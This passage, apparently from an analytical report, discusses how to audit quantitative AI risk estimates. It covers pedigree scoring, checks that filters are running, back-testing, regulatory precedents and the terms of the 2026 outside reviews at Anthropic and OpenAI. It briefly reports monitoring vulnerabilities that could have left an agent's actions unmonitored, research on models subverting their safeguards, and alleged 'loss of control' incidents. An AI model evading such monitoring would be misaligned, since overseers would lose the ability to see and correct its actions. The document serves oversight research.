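The total is 4 out of a possible 16, which gives the 0.25 in the register.

A low score matters only if the result depends on the input. Van der Sluijs and colleagues therefore plot each input's strength against its contribution to the uncertainty of the result, and look for inputs that are both weak and influential. They tried this on the official Dutch estimate of solvent emissions from paint, which was 52,000 tonnes in 1998 with a 95% range of plus or minus 15%. The national sales figures scored 0.7 to 0.8. The assumed solvent content of imported paint scored about 0.3 and was the most problematic input on the plot. In the invented case, a score of 0.25 would be alarming for the number of attempts,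 which dominates the uncertainty, but tolerable for the first step.

The plot can mislead when an input is very weak. Van der Sluijs and colleagues found this possibility in an energy model with about 300 variables. If scientists understand something poorly, the model probably represents it poorly too, and a better version might be much more sensitive to it. Averaging can also hide a low score on one criterion. One of the paint sales figures scored 3, 3.5 and 4 on the first three criteria and 0 on validation, but its overall score was still 0.7. An auditor should read the separate scores as well as the average.

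The scores are better used to decide where to look next than to set error ranges for a simulation. Software for life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's environmental effects, routinely converts such scores into error ranges, but *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?* (2026) warns that the conversion is itself a model, with its own assumptions and errors. A score of 0.25, for example, does not imply that the true value lies within a factor of 3.

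### Which inputs to check

A large risk model may have 100 inputs, and tracing each one takes time. Suppose the auditor picks 20 at random and finds that 3 are wrong. The observed error rate is 15%, but a small sample needs a starting assumption. With a uniform prior, under which every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the check, the expected rate among the rest is:

(3 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 18%

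The prior has the same effect as adding one wrong input and one right one to the sample. Of the 80 unchecked inputs, the auditor should expect 14 or 15 to be wrong, with a 95% range of about 3 to 31. With so few checks, the choice of prior noticeably changes the estimate. If the auditor's experience of similar models were equivalent to having seen 1 error in 20 inputs, adding that to the sample would give 4 errors in 40, and the auditor would expect 8 of the 80 to be wrong.

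Both calculations treat the inputs as interchangeable. If all three errors came from one spreadsheet, the auditor should check everything else that came from it and expect a lower error rate among inputs from other sources.

Random sampling is the wrong way to check the inputs that matter most. If five of the 100 inputs determine nearly the whole result, a random sample of 20 has about a 32% chance of including none of them and a one-in-4,900 chance of including all five. An error rate also weights all inputs equally, even though their importance varies greatly. Fourteen errors in minor inputs might shift the estimate by 2%, while one tenfold error in the number of attempts would shift it tenfold. The power-line case also suggests that influential inputs can be worse than average, so a sample full of well-documented minor figures may make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

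A sensible auditor checks every input that strongly affects the estimate and a sample of the rest. The auditor should also check every source used for several inputs, every safeguard the analyst assumed was working, and anything the analyst entered as a fixed fact, since a sensitivity analysis doesn't vary it.

### Are the safeguards on?

An audit should check whether a filter is running, because a design document shows only that engineers planned it. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its filters had been off for part of its contractor traffic.

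The auditor can begin by listing every route a request can take to the AI system, including routes for staff, contractors, testers and customers still on an older version. For each route, the number of requests the system answered should match the number the filter examined. If the system answered 10 million requests and the filter logged 9.9 million, somebody has to account for the other 100,000. The auditor can make this comparison without judging what counts as dangerous, and it covers past requests as well as current ones.

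Next, the auditor sends harmless test requests that the filter ought to block, testing each route separately. If 300 requests are spread across all traffic in proportion to volume, a route with 1% of the traffic will get about three. If the auditor sends 300 on that route alone and the filter blocks them all, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate for requests of that kind. The auditor should repeat the tests at unannounced times, since a filter that works on the day of the audit may have been off the week before.

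Human safeguards need similar tests. If the risk model includes a monitoring team that stops half of all attacks, the auditor can raise a false alarm at three in the morning and time the response. The auditor can't test some protections, such as the security teams of the small companies in the invented case. The register should list those as uncertain inputs with ranges.

### Repeating the calculation

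The auditor now recalculates the estimate from the register, without using the developer's code. In the invented case this takes a minute. In a large model, it can reveal errors such as a monthly count multiplied by a yearly probability, or an input that someone corrected in the text but not in the program.

Saltelli and colleagues cite US government guidelines from 2002, under which outsiders should be able to repeat an agency's analysis with the same data and methods. According to the guidelines, the main benefit is that the public can see how much the result depends on the agency's choices. But Saltelli and colleagues observe that researchers rarely reproduce a model unless it is already disputed, because the work brings little credit.

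An audit should check the sensitivity analysis in the same way. Lo Piano points out in *Sensitivity auditing* that the analyst must also choose which inputs to treat as uncertain, what ranges to give them and which method to use. An auditor who repeats the analysis with the developer's ranges will only confirm the developer's opinion of which inputs matter.

### Challenging the structure and the scenario list

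A risk model can be calculated correctly and still misrepresent the system it describes. For Yucca Mountain, the proposed American store for nuclear waste, engineers built a safety model from 286 smaller models and assumed that water would seep down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found, at the depth of the store, a form of chlorine left by atmospheric nuclear tests, which meant that water had come down from the surface within decades. The rate was revised to about 3 metres a year. Saltelli and colleagues, who take the case from a book by Orrin Pilkey and Linda Pilkey-Jarvis, trace the error to treating the rock as uniform when it was full of cracks. Varying the rate within the original range could not have exposed the error, because the revised rate was about 3,000 times the top of that range.

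To test the scenario list, the auditor can ask a second team to write its own list before seeing the developer's. Suppose the developer has 9 scenarios, the second team has 10, and 6 appear on both. The second team found two-thirds of the developer's scenarios. If its 10 scenarios are also two-thirds of all possible scenarios, the total is 15. The two lists together contain 13, so about two are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because two teams that read the same reports tend to think of the same scenarios. The developer can still add the four scenarios that only the second team found.

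The same team can build a second risk model, which should start from different evidence if possible. The first model in the invented case works forward from attempts, so the second might work backward from losses. If insurers covering a quarter of the small companies paid for three AI-assisted attacks in four years, that implies 12 attacks across all the companies, or three a year, compared with one a year in the first model. With only three claims, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 a year. The two models are therefore consistent, but neither gives the other much support. If both take the $10 million per attack from the same report, comparing their dollar estimates can't reveal an error in that figure.

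Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely favoured using several models. When models with different assumptions give different results, an auditor can look for the assumption responsible. Different results may still support the same decision. If one model puts the yearly damage at $10 million and another at $30 million, but both rank identity checks above a better filter, a developer can choose between the two measures, but a regulator with a limit of $20 million can't tell whether the damage exceeds it. Jackson and colleagues leave open how to combine the outputs of different models. Weather forecasters give more weight to models with better records, but AI risk models have almost no records.

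### Framing and interests

Unlike the checks so far, sensitivity auditing does not assume that the analysts wanted the right answer. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) defines it as an extension of sensitivity analysis to the whole modelling process, including motives, power relations and the values built into a model. Saltelli and colleagues set it out in seven rules. Four overlap with steps above: hunt for assumptions, find the sensitive ones before a critic does, aim for transparency, and analyse the whole chain of reasoning at once with the main question in view. The other three are to check whether the mathematics is there to explain or to impress, whether the analysts have suppressed uncertainty, and whether they have calculated the right thing.

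A developer can easily suppress uncertainty in ways that are hard to detect. If the developer narrows the range for the third step from 0.01–0.10 to 0.04–0.06, the uplift runs from $3 million to $7 million, below the $10 million limit. With the original range, it reaches $15 million. The best guess is the same either way, and an auditor can tell which range is honest only by checking its pedigree. Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer's test that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of answers is narrow enough to be useful.

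People also exaggerate uncertainty when it suits them. Tobacco companies did this about smoking, and Saltelli and colleagues cite an account of American industry doing it to hold off stricter limits on beryllium, a toxic metal. An AI developer might want a narrow range when seeking approval for a release and a wide one when arguing against a new law, so an auditor can compare what the developer told different audiences about the same input.

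Van der Sluijs and colleagues have a separate scoring sheet for assumptions that makes some of these checks routine. Reviewers score whether other experts would have made the same assumption, whether lack of time or money forced it, and how much the analyst's views and interests could have influenced it. In one Dutch study of the growing season, reviewers listed 23 assumptions, examined the seven they thought most important, and found that the choice of climate model was one of the weakest.

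Saltelli and colleagues also want people outside the profession to take part, including those the decision affects. This has practical value, since the owner of a small company knows whether anybody watches its network at night. But participation can end in deadlock. When researchers listed the 30 steps and assumptions in a calculation of a nuclear accident's cost, the people they consulted largely rejected the model as a basis for policy. Saltelli and colleagues also admit that opponents of regulation can use demands for transparency to slow it down. Sensitivity auditing has no pass mark, so two competent auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model. It works best as a list of questions the developer must answer in writing.

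### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what happened. The auditor needs a scoring rule that rewards honesty, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The best-known is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an analyst believes that an attack has a 30% chance of succeeding and wants the lowest expected penalty:

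| Forecast the analyst reports | Expected penalty, plain difference | Expected penalty, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The analyst does better under the plain difference by claiming that the attack can't succeed, but does best under the Brier score by answering honestly, whatever they believe.

For counts, the auditor can use the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed count. The invented model predicts an average of one success a year, while a rival model might predict three. The invented model assigns a probability of about 6% to a year with three successes and the rival assigns about 22%, so one such year favours the rival by 3.7 to 1. Five such years in a row would favour it by about 650 to 1.

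Back-testing works only if the incident record is sound. If two-thirds of successful attacks go unreported, three a year will look like one, and the back-test will favor the wrong model. Jackson and colleagues note that sources differ widely, particularly on damage. A back-test must also exclude any information the forecaster could not have had at the time, which is difficult when a language model supplied the estimates, because its training data may include the outcome.

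A failed forecast shows that something is wrong but not what. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, made this point about complex models, where the fault could lie in the theory, the data or the way the modellers conceived the problem. Forecasting each step separately helps locate the error. The invented model predicts 200 break-ins, 20 intruders with administrator rights and one success. If investigators count 200, 60 and 3, the error is in the second step, the share of intruders who gain administrator rights.

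A crude comparison can also show that an estimate is doubtful. Saltelli and colleagues describe how one model put AIDS deaths in South Africa in 1999 at 250,000, when 375,000 people had died there of all causes. A later model gave 92,000. The comparison with total deaths cast doubt on the first figure but couldn't establish the right one. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for numerical AI forecasts. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, people know to review the model, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage is much harder to refute.

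### When nobody can observe the outcome

Back-testing is nearly useless for catastrophes. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of some disaster at one in 100,000 and a critic puts it at one in 1,000. After ten years without a disaster, the logarithmic score favours the developer by only 1.01 to 1. Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can show such a model is valid without the outcomes it is meant to prevent.

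Their workshop proposed partial substitutes, including treating a stable result and a stable ranking of the inputs as signs of quality. Sensitivity analysis can reveal this stability.

A stable model can still be wrong. Suppose the police survey behind the figure of 1,000 attempts missed two-thirds of all attempts. The inputs would keep their ranking and the calculation would be reproducible, but the estimate would be a third of the true figure. A developer could also improve its stability results by narrowing the ranges.

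The objection is right, but the measures are still useful because failing them is more informative than passing. Suppose half of all risk models are accurate to within a factor of 3, and 90% of the accurate models and 70% of the others pass a stability test. Passing raises the probability that a model is accurate from 50% to only 56%, while failing lowers it to 25%. These percentages are invented, but the asymmetry will appear whenever most inaccurate models can pass. An auditor can therefore reject an estimate because it is unstable, but should give it little credit for passing.

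Controlled trials come closer to testing accuracy. Even if nobody can observe the catastrophe, researchers can measure one step toward it, for example by testing novice hackers with and without an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before feeding them into the model, so that the trial tests the model as well as supplying data. They expect trials to become more necessary as criminals adopt AI in ways that outsiders can't see, because the records of attacks without AI that provide the baseline will disappear.

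Such trials need many participants when the probabilities are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.025 to 0.05 at the third step, at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 900 people in each group. With 50 in each, they would expect one or two successes without AI and two or three with it. If they made the exercise easier, so that 30% succeeded without AI, they would need roughly 140 people per group to test whether AI doubles the odds of success. But applying that result to the harder task would mean assuming that AI helps as much against an alert defender as against an inattentive one, and that assumption would need its own entry in the register.

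The workshop also preferred updates triggered by evidence to a purely calendar-based schedule. On such a schedule, analysts would fall behind when AI advances quickly and waste effort when nothing has happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest looking for signs that an assumption has failed in threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI systems. The expiry conditions in the register determine which signs to look for. In the entry above, the six-month limit is only a fallback in case everyone misses the other signs.

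### Reporting what would change the conclusion

An audit report that says "we found 17 errors" is of little use to the person deciding on the release. What that person needs to know is how far each input would have to move before the decision changed. In the invented case, the uplift reaches the $10 million limit if any one of these is true and everything else stays the same:

- the third step succeeds 7.5% of the time with AI, instead of 5%
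- attackers make 2,000 attempts a year, instead of 1,000
- each success costs $20 million, instead of $10 million

The 7.5% is within the register's range for the third step, and one of the three experts estimated 10%. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the uplift is below the limit, though the auditor can't say that it is above. Smaller errors can also combine to push the uplift over the limit. With 1,400 attempts and 6.1% for the third step, the uplift is just over $10 million, though neither change would be enough alone.

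The auditor should also report what they could not check and why. If the developer withheld the logs for one route into its system, the auditor should record the finding for that route as "unknown" and calculate the uplift as if the filter there were off.

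## Who can audit these models, and with what access?

An auditor can record a missing log as "unknown", but needs some power over the developer to obtain it. That power can come from a statute, a contract, or a rule against using an estimate until someone has reviewed it. Outside reviewers of AI risk estimates have so far relied on contracts, whose terms the developer negotiates.

### Three precedents

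The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. Its executive summary compared the danger from reactors with the danger from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power quoted it freely. After years of criticism, the Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

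In 1978 the Lewis committee reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that their error bounds were greatly understated. The data were thin, and the analysts had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause. The committee also found the calculations hard to follow and the summary a poor description of the study. It still thought the method was sound and wanted the Commission to use it more. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

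The committee had no power to compel anyone, but it hardly needed any, because its client owned the study and had published it with long technical appendices. An AI developer, however, owns its own estimate and decides how much of the analysis behind it to publish.

According to the National Research Council, the Commission has since built an independent risk model for every American nuclear plant, which it compares with the owner's model. But at existing plants it reviews the owner's model in detail only when the owner submits it to support a request to change the plant's licence.

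Banks use models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking banks to subject these models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people who are independent of the model's developers, understand the model, and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. These critics can be the bank's own staff. In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with a version that is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI. Neither version has the force of law, but bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records and can order it to fix unsafe practices.

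Florida set up a commission in 1995 to review the computer models that insurers use to estimate hurricane losses. The commission publishes standards covering meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial methods and software. Specialists visit the modelling firm to examine its code and data. The commission then discusses trade secrets in closed session before voting on whether to accept the model. Firms don't have to submit their models, but insurers can't base their residential hurricane rates on a model the commission hasn't accepted, so a firm that refuses loses customers. Florida also pays for a public model, built at a state university, which gives regulators a second estimate.

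The Florida system is the most useful precedent for AI because it lets reviewers see everything relevant without making the modelling firms publish their secrets. The public learns which standards the model met. However, an AI reviewer has few outcomes to check a model against, while the commission has decades of storms and insurance claims.

### What AI reviewers have seen

The terms of three reviews in 2026 differed considerably. METR has published its terms with Anthropic. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of a smaller review that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, carried out at OpenAI.

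| Review | What the reviewers could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, July to August | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact the public summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review |
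| Automated R&D section of Anthropic's report, November | The private report, extensive internal data and interviews with researchers | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose this and whether its findings depended on it |

Jurkovic and colleagues state in the October review that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during publication. A reader can infer that three qualified people read the company's argument and were free, in this instance, to report what they thought of it, but not that they checked the facts it relied on.

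The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it. Suppose companies commission ten reviews on such terms, seven are favourable and three critical, and the companies block two of the critical ones. Even if every published review is honest, the public sees seven favourable reviews out of eight, or 88%, when the true share is 70%. Announcing every review before it starts would fix this, because people would notice if one didn't appear.

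In November, METR could compare the report with internal data, so its agreement is stronger evidence that the report is right. A review that is unlikely to find errors gives little reassurance when it finds none. As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that an important input is wrong. If reading the report alone would expose such an error 10% of the time, a clean review lowers that chance only to 18%. If working with the internal data would expose it 60% of the time, a clean review lowers the chance to 9%.

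Deeper access also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the speed-up in research as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it hid how close the company thought it was to its own threshold.

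Readers can't retrace most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted so much. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It also concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, in a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. METR had seen far more than it could show, so readers learned little more in November than in October unless they trusted METR.

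The OpenAI exercise gave readers the least information, since OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got only a broad summary. The reviewers found serious gaps in the monitoring as of July. These included several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

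METR has published other reviews on better terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions, so readers can judge the argument largely on the published evidence. When METR reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it published both reviews, listed the differences between them and recommended the first, which covered the report as METR first received it. Publishing both shows what a company changed in response to criticism, which a single polished review would hide.

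### The promises of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

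Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what was redacted.

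Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The inactive filters affected that chapter, so an independent check of its facts would be particularly useful. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards.

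Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, could choose its examiner and end the examination, although ending METR's access after a critical finding would attract a lot of attention.

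OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

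These are serious projects, but they don't give assessors the access an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

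Conversations with staff matter because an employee may know that a filter was off even if no document records it. Apollo can't publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. None audits a complete risk estimate either. They test particular inputs, such as the quality of the alignment tests, and someone would still have to check how OpenAI combines those inputs into an overall judgment of risk.

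### What the rules require

Auditors of a risk estimate check whether the estimate is right, while compliance auditors check whether the developer did what it said it would do. In the invented case, a compliance auditor confirms that the developer estimated the uplift, compared it with the $10 million limit and acted accordingly. The developer passes even if the true uplift is $15 million instead of the estimated $5 million.

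The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to covering the estimate. It asks providers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods for both risk modelling and risk estimation, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define these methods and that experts have no consensus on them. Providers who sign must also have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The Code doesn't require these evaluators to audit the risk model that turns their test results into an estimate. Signing is voluntary, but the law requires these providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission can demand documents and impose fines.

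California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires no independent audit of either kind. Legislators removed an annual audit requirement that was in an earlier draft. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years, which could help investigators after an accident.

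California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, set rules on their independence and provide a way to report misconduct. It covers audits that other state laws require, so it wouldn't itself require anyone to have a risk estimate audited. Since SB 53 requires no audits, the register alone would do little to give outsiders access to frontier developers' risk models.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits check whether a developer complies with its own framework, and they could catch important failures. For example, if a framework commits the developer to running filters on all traffic, an auditor who finds 100,000 unfiltered requests has found both a breach and a wrong input to the risk estimate. But the auditor is not required to assess whether the estimate itself is sound.

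Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise less. Many published frameworks say that a company "may consider" a step or will act "as appropriate", and an auditor can hardly ever find a breach of such wording. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin accused Anthropic of writing a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei defended the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable when the science changes every few months, but it leaves the auditor less to test. A law that relies on compliance audits therefore needs to set a minimum for what developers promise in their frameworks.

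The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could meet either pledge without letting anyone recalculate a risk estimate.

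So none of these rules expressly requires an independent audit of the estimate. The Code requires companies to produce the estimate, and a regulator dissatisfied with it can ask questions. A simple improvement would be to require an auditor to trace the few inputs that most affect the result and report any that the developer can't support.

### Independence, payment and liability

The companies choose their evaluators, which concerns experts, according to Reuters. A company can invite back the reviewers who cause the least trouble, which gives reviewers who want access next year a reason to be lenient.

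Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donors and public bodies. The same article reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is also one of Anthropic's evaluators. Even if its testing is excellent, Faculty would be a poor choice to judge whether those safeguards work. In OpenAI's case, Goodfire reportedly turned down an acquisition worth more than $5 billion. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it also shows how close evaluators and developers can become.

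Refusing companies' money solves only part of the problem, because donors can have interests too and may not want to fund routine annual audits indefinitely. If a public body collected a levy from developers and used it to appoint auditors, companies would fund the audits without choosing who does them. But the public body may choose badly or give in to political pressure.

Liability currently gives reviewers a reason to stay silent. One contract seen by Reuters bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A reviewer who reveals too much therefore risks a lawsuit, while one who misses a danger probably risks only embarrassment. Accountants also have a reason to report problems, because investors can sue a firm that negligently approves false accounts. Extending that liability to AI auditors would make them more careful, but it could also drive away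 small non-profits, which could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. A workable rule would probably cap the damages and protect auditors who report in good faith.

Courts can also force disclosure after something has gone wrong. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents that a voluntary evaluator could not insist on seeing. But lawsuits usually come after the harm that a risk estimate is supposed to help prevent.

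### The case for redaction

Developers have serious reasons for keeping evidence secret. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the heavy redactions made METR's November work harder to check. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat, he argues that revealing what drives the company's speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was assessing. Details of how someone got past a biological filter are dangerous because they could help others do the same. Reviewers who work at several companies could also carry secrets between them, even by accident.

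This argument is strongest for training methods and instructions for causing harm, and much weaker for facts such as what share of traffic had no filter, how many transcripts a person read, or how wide an input's range was, because publishing those would rarely help a competitor build a better model. But information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks, and the company then has an interest in a broad interpretation of its right to redact.

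In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) supports outside review but thinks it is premature to call it "auditing" or "verifying". An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She thinks the field can't develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

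She is right about the present state of the science, and her point is a reason not to treat any single review as a certificate. But auditors can already check some facts, including whether a filter was running and whether a stated figure matches the company's logs. If evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second team could examine it and report separately whether they reach the same conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but not just one group's judgement. Jackson and colleagues favour independent evaluation along with tiered disclosure, which would let a regulator see more than the public does.

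### A shortage of auditors

Few specialists can do this work. METR appears in most of the reviews described here, and the OpenAI monitoring exercise had one researcher from each organisation, so a second team may be hard to find. One safeguard under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but leave fewer specialists available for each audit. At Anthropic, METR's embedded team instead works separately from colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects, which requires fewer staff but relies on them to keep information confidential.

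The most obvious candidates for auditors are former employees of AI companies, who know where to look but may hold shares or hope to return. Cooling-off periods reduce the second conflict of interest but worsen the shortage of auditors. Regulators could train statisticians, accountants and safety engineers from other industries to do much of the work, since tracing an input or counting filtered requests doesn't require knowing how to build a frontier model.

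Japan's nuclear industry shows the danger of developing expertise in risk assessment too late. In 2003 the regulator let plant owners choose whether to carry out risk assessments, reasoning that these lay outside the legal framework for licensing. When the National Research Council's committee met Japanese officials in November 2012, more than a year after the Fukushima accident, the regulator still had no staff who specialised in risk assessment.

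## Which decisions can a flawed estimate still support?

Companies and regulators have to act before auditors have checked every input, and some decisions tolerate much bigger errors than others. Suppose that in the invented case a safeguard costs $3 million a year and halves the harm, so it pays for itself if expected harm exceeds $6 million a year. The estimate of $10 million is above that threshold, but it is too uncertain to settle whether the safeguard is worth buying. Even if the errors in its inputs are independent, the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 12, so the true figure could be anywhere from about $0.8 million to $120 million. At the low end the company would spend $3 million to prevent $0.4 million of harm, and at the high end it would prevent $60 million.

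Now suppose the company has already decided to spend $3 million and must choose between two measures. One halves the success rate of the second step, gaining administrator rights. The other cuts the success rate of the third step, copying and locking the data, by a fifth. Harm is the product of the inputs, so the first measure prevents 50% of it and the second prevents 20%:

| True harm a year | Prevented by halving the second step's rate | Prevented by cutting the third step's rate by a fifth |
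|---|---|---|
| $0.8 million | $0.4 million | $0.16 million |
| $10 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| $120 million | $60 million | $24 million |

The first measure is better in every row, whatever the number of attempts or the damage per success, so the company can decide which to buy first without knowing whether either is worth the money.

### Four uses of an estimate

| Use | What the estimate has to get right | Errors that do little damage |
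|---|---|---|
| Ranking safeguards | How much each safeguard reduces harm relative to the others | Any error that scales all the options equally |
| Deciding what to measure next | Honest ranges, and which inputs could change a decision | A wrong best guess, if the range includes the truth |
| Pricing or budgeting for loss | Average harm, and how much harm varies from year to year | Small errors that the next price revision can correct |
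| Certifying that risk is below a limit | An upper bound that covers every important scenario | Errors that make the estimate too high |

People can rank safeguards without an estimate of total harm. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts judged 27 measures that AI companies could take. Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, and 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be. These figures are useful for choosing which measures to start with. But they don't measure the size of each measure's effect, so one that nearly everyone expects to help slightly could outrank one that fewer people expect to help a lot.

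An analyst deciding what to study next should first identify which inputs affect the decision. The number of attempts contributes most to the uncertainty of the invented estimate, but counting attempts wouldn't help the analyst choose between the two measures above, because that choice doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Testing whether the first measure really halves the second step's success rate would be much more useful.

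Pricing insurance requires an estimate of the absolute level of risk. An insurer that charged $10 million a year would probably lose money, because the average harm over a twelvefold range is about $22 million. A company that covers its own losses also has to allow for bad years. If it expects one successful attack a year and sets aside $30 million, that is enough in 98% of years, but if the true average is three, it falls short in 35% of years. Insurers normally reduce such risks by covering many clients, but this works poorly if a new AI system makes all the clients easier to attack at once.

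Certification is the most demanding use, and it may also need a different risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a model for deciding whether a system has crossed a threshold should be clearest near that threshold, whereas a model for choosing safeguards should accurately represent the causes of harm. They expect thresholds fixed in advance to need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does.

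### When the ranking would fail

Halving the second step's rate is the better choice if both measures cost the same and work as described. It would prevent less harm per dollar than the other measure if it cost more than two and a half times as much. It would also be the worse choice if it cut the success rate by less than a fifth in practice, which is possible if its designers tested it only against attacks they already knew.

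Attackers may be able to bypass the second step. If more than 60% of the harm comes through a route that skips the second step but not the third, the third-step measure prevents more harm. Repeated attempts also make the second-step measure less effective. An intruder who can make 28 independent tries at that step will usually succeed even if the measure halves each try's chance of working, so it would prevent slightly less than 20% of the harm.

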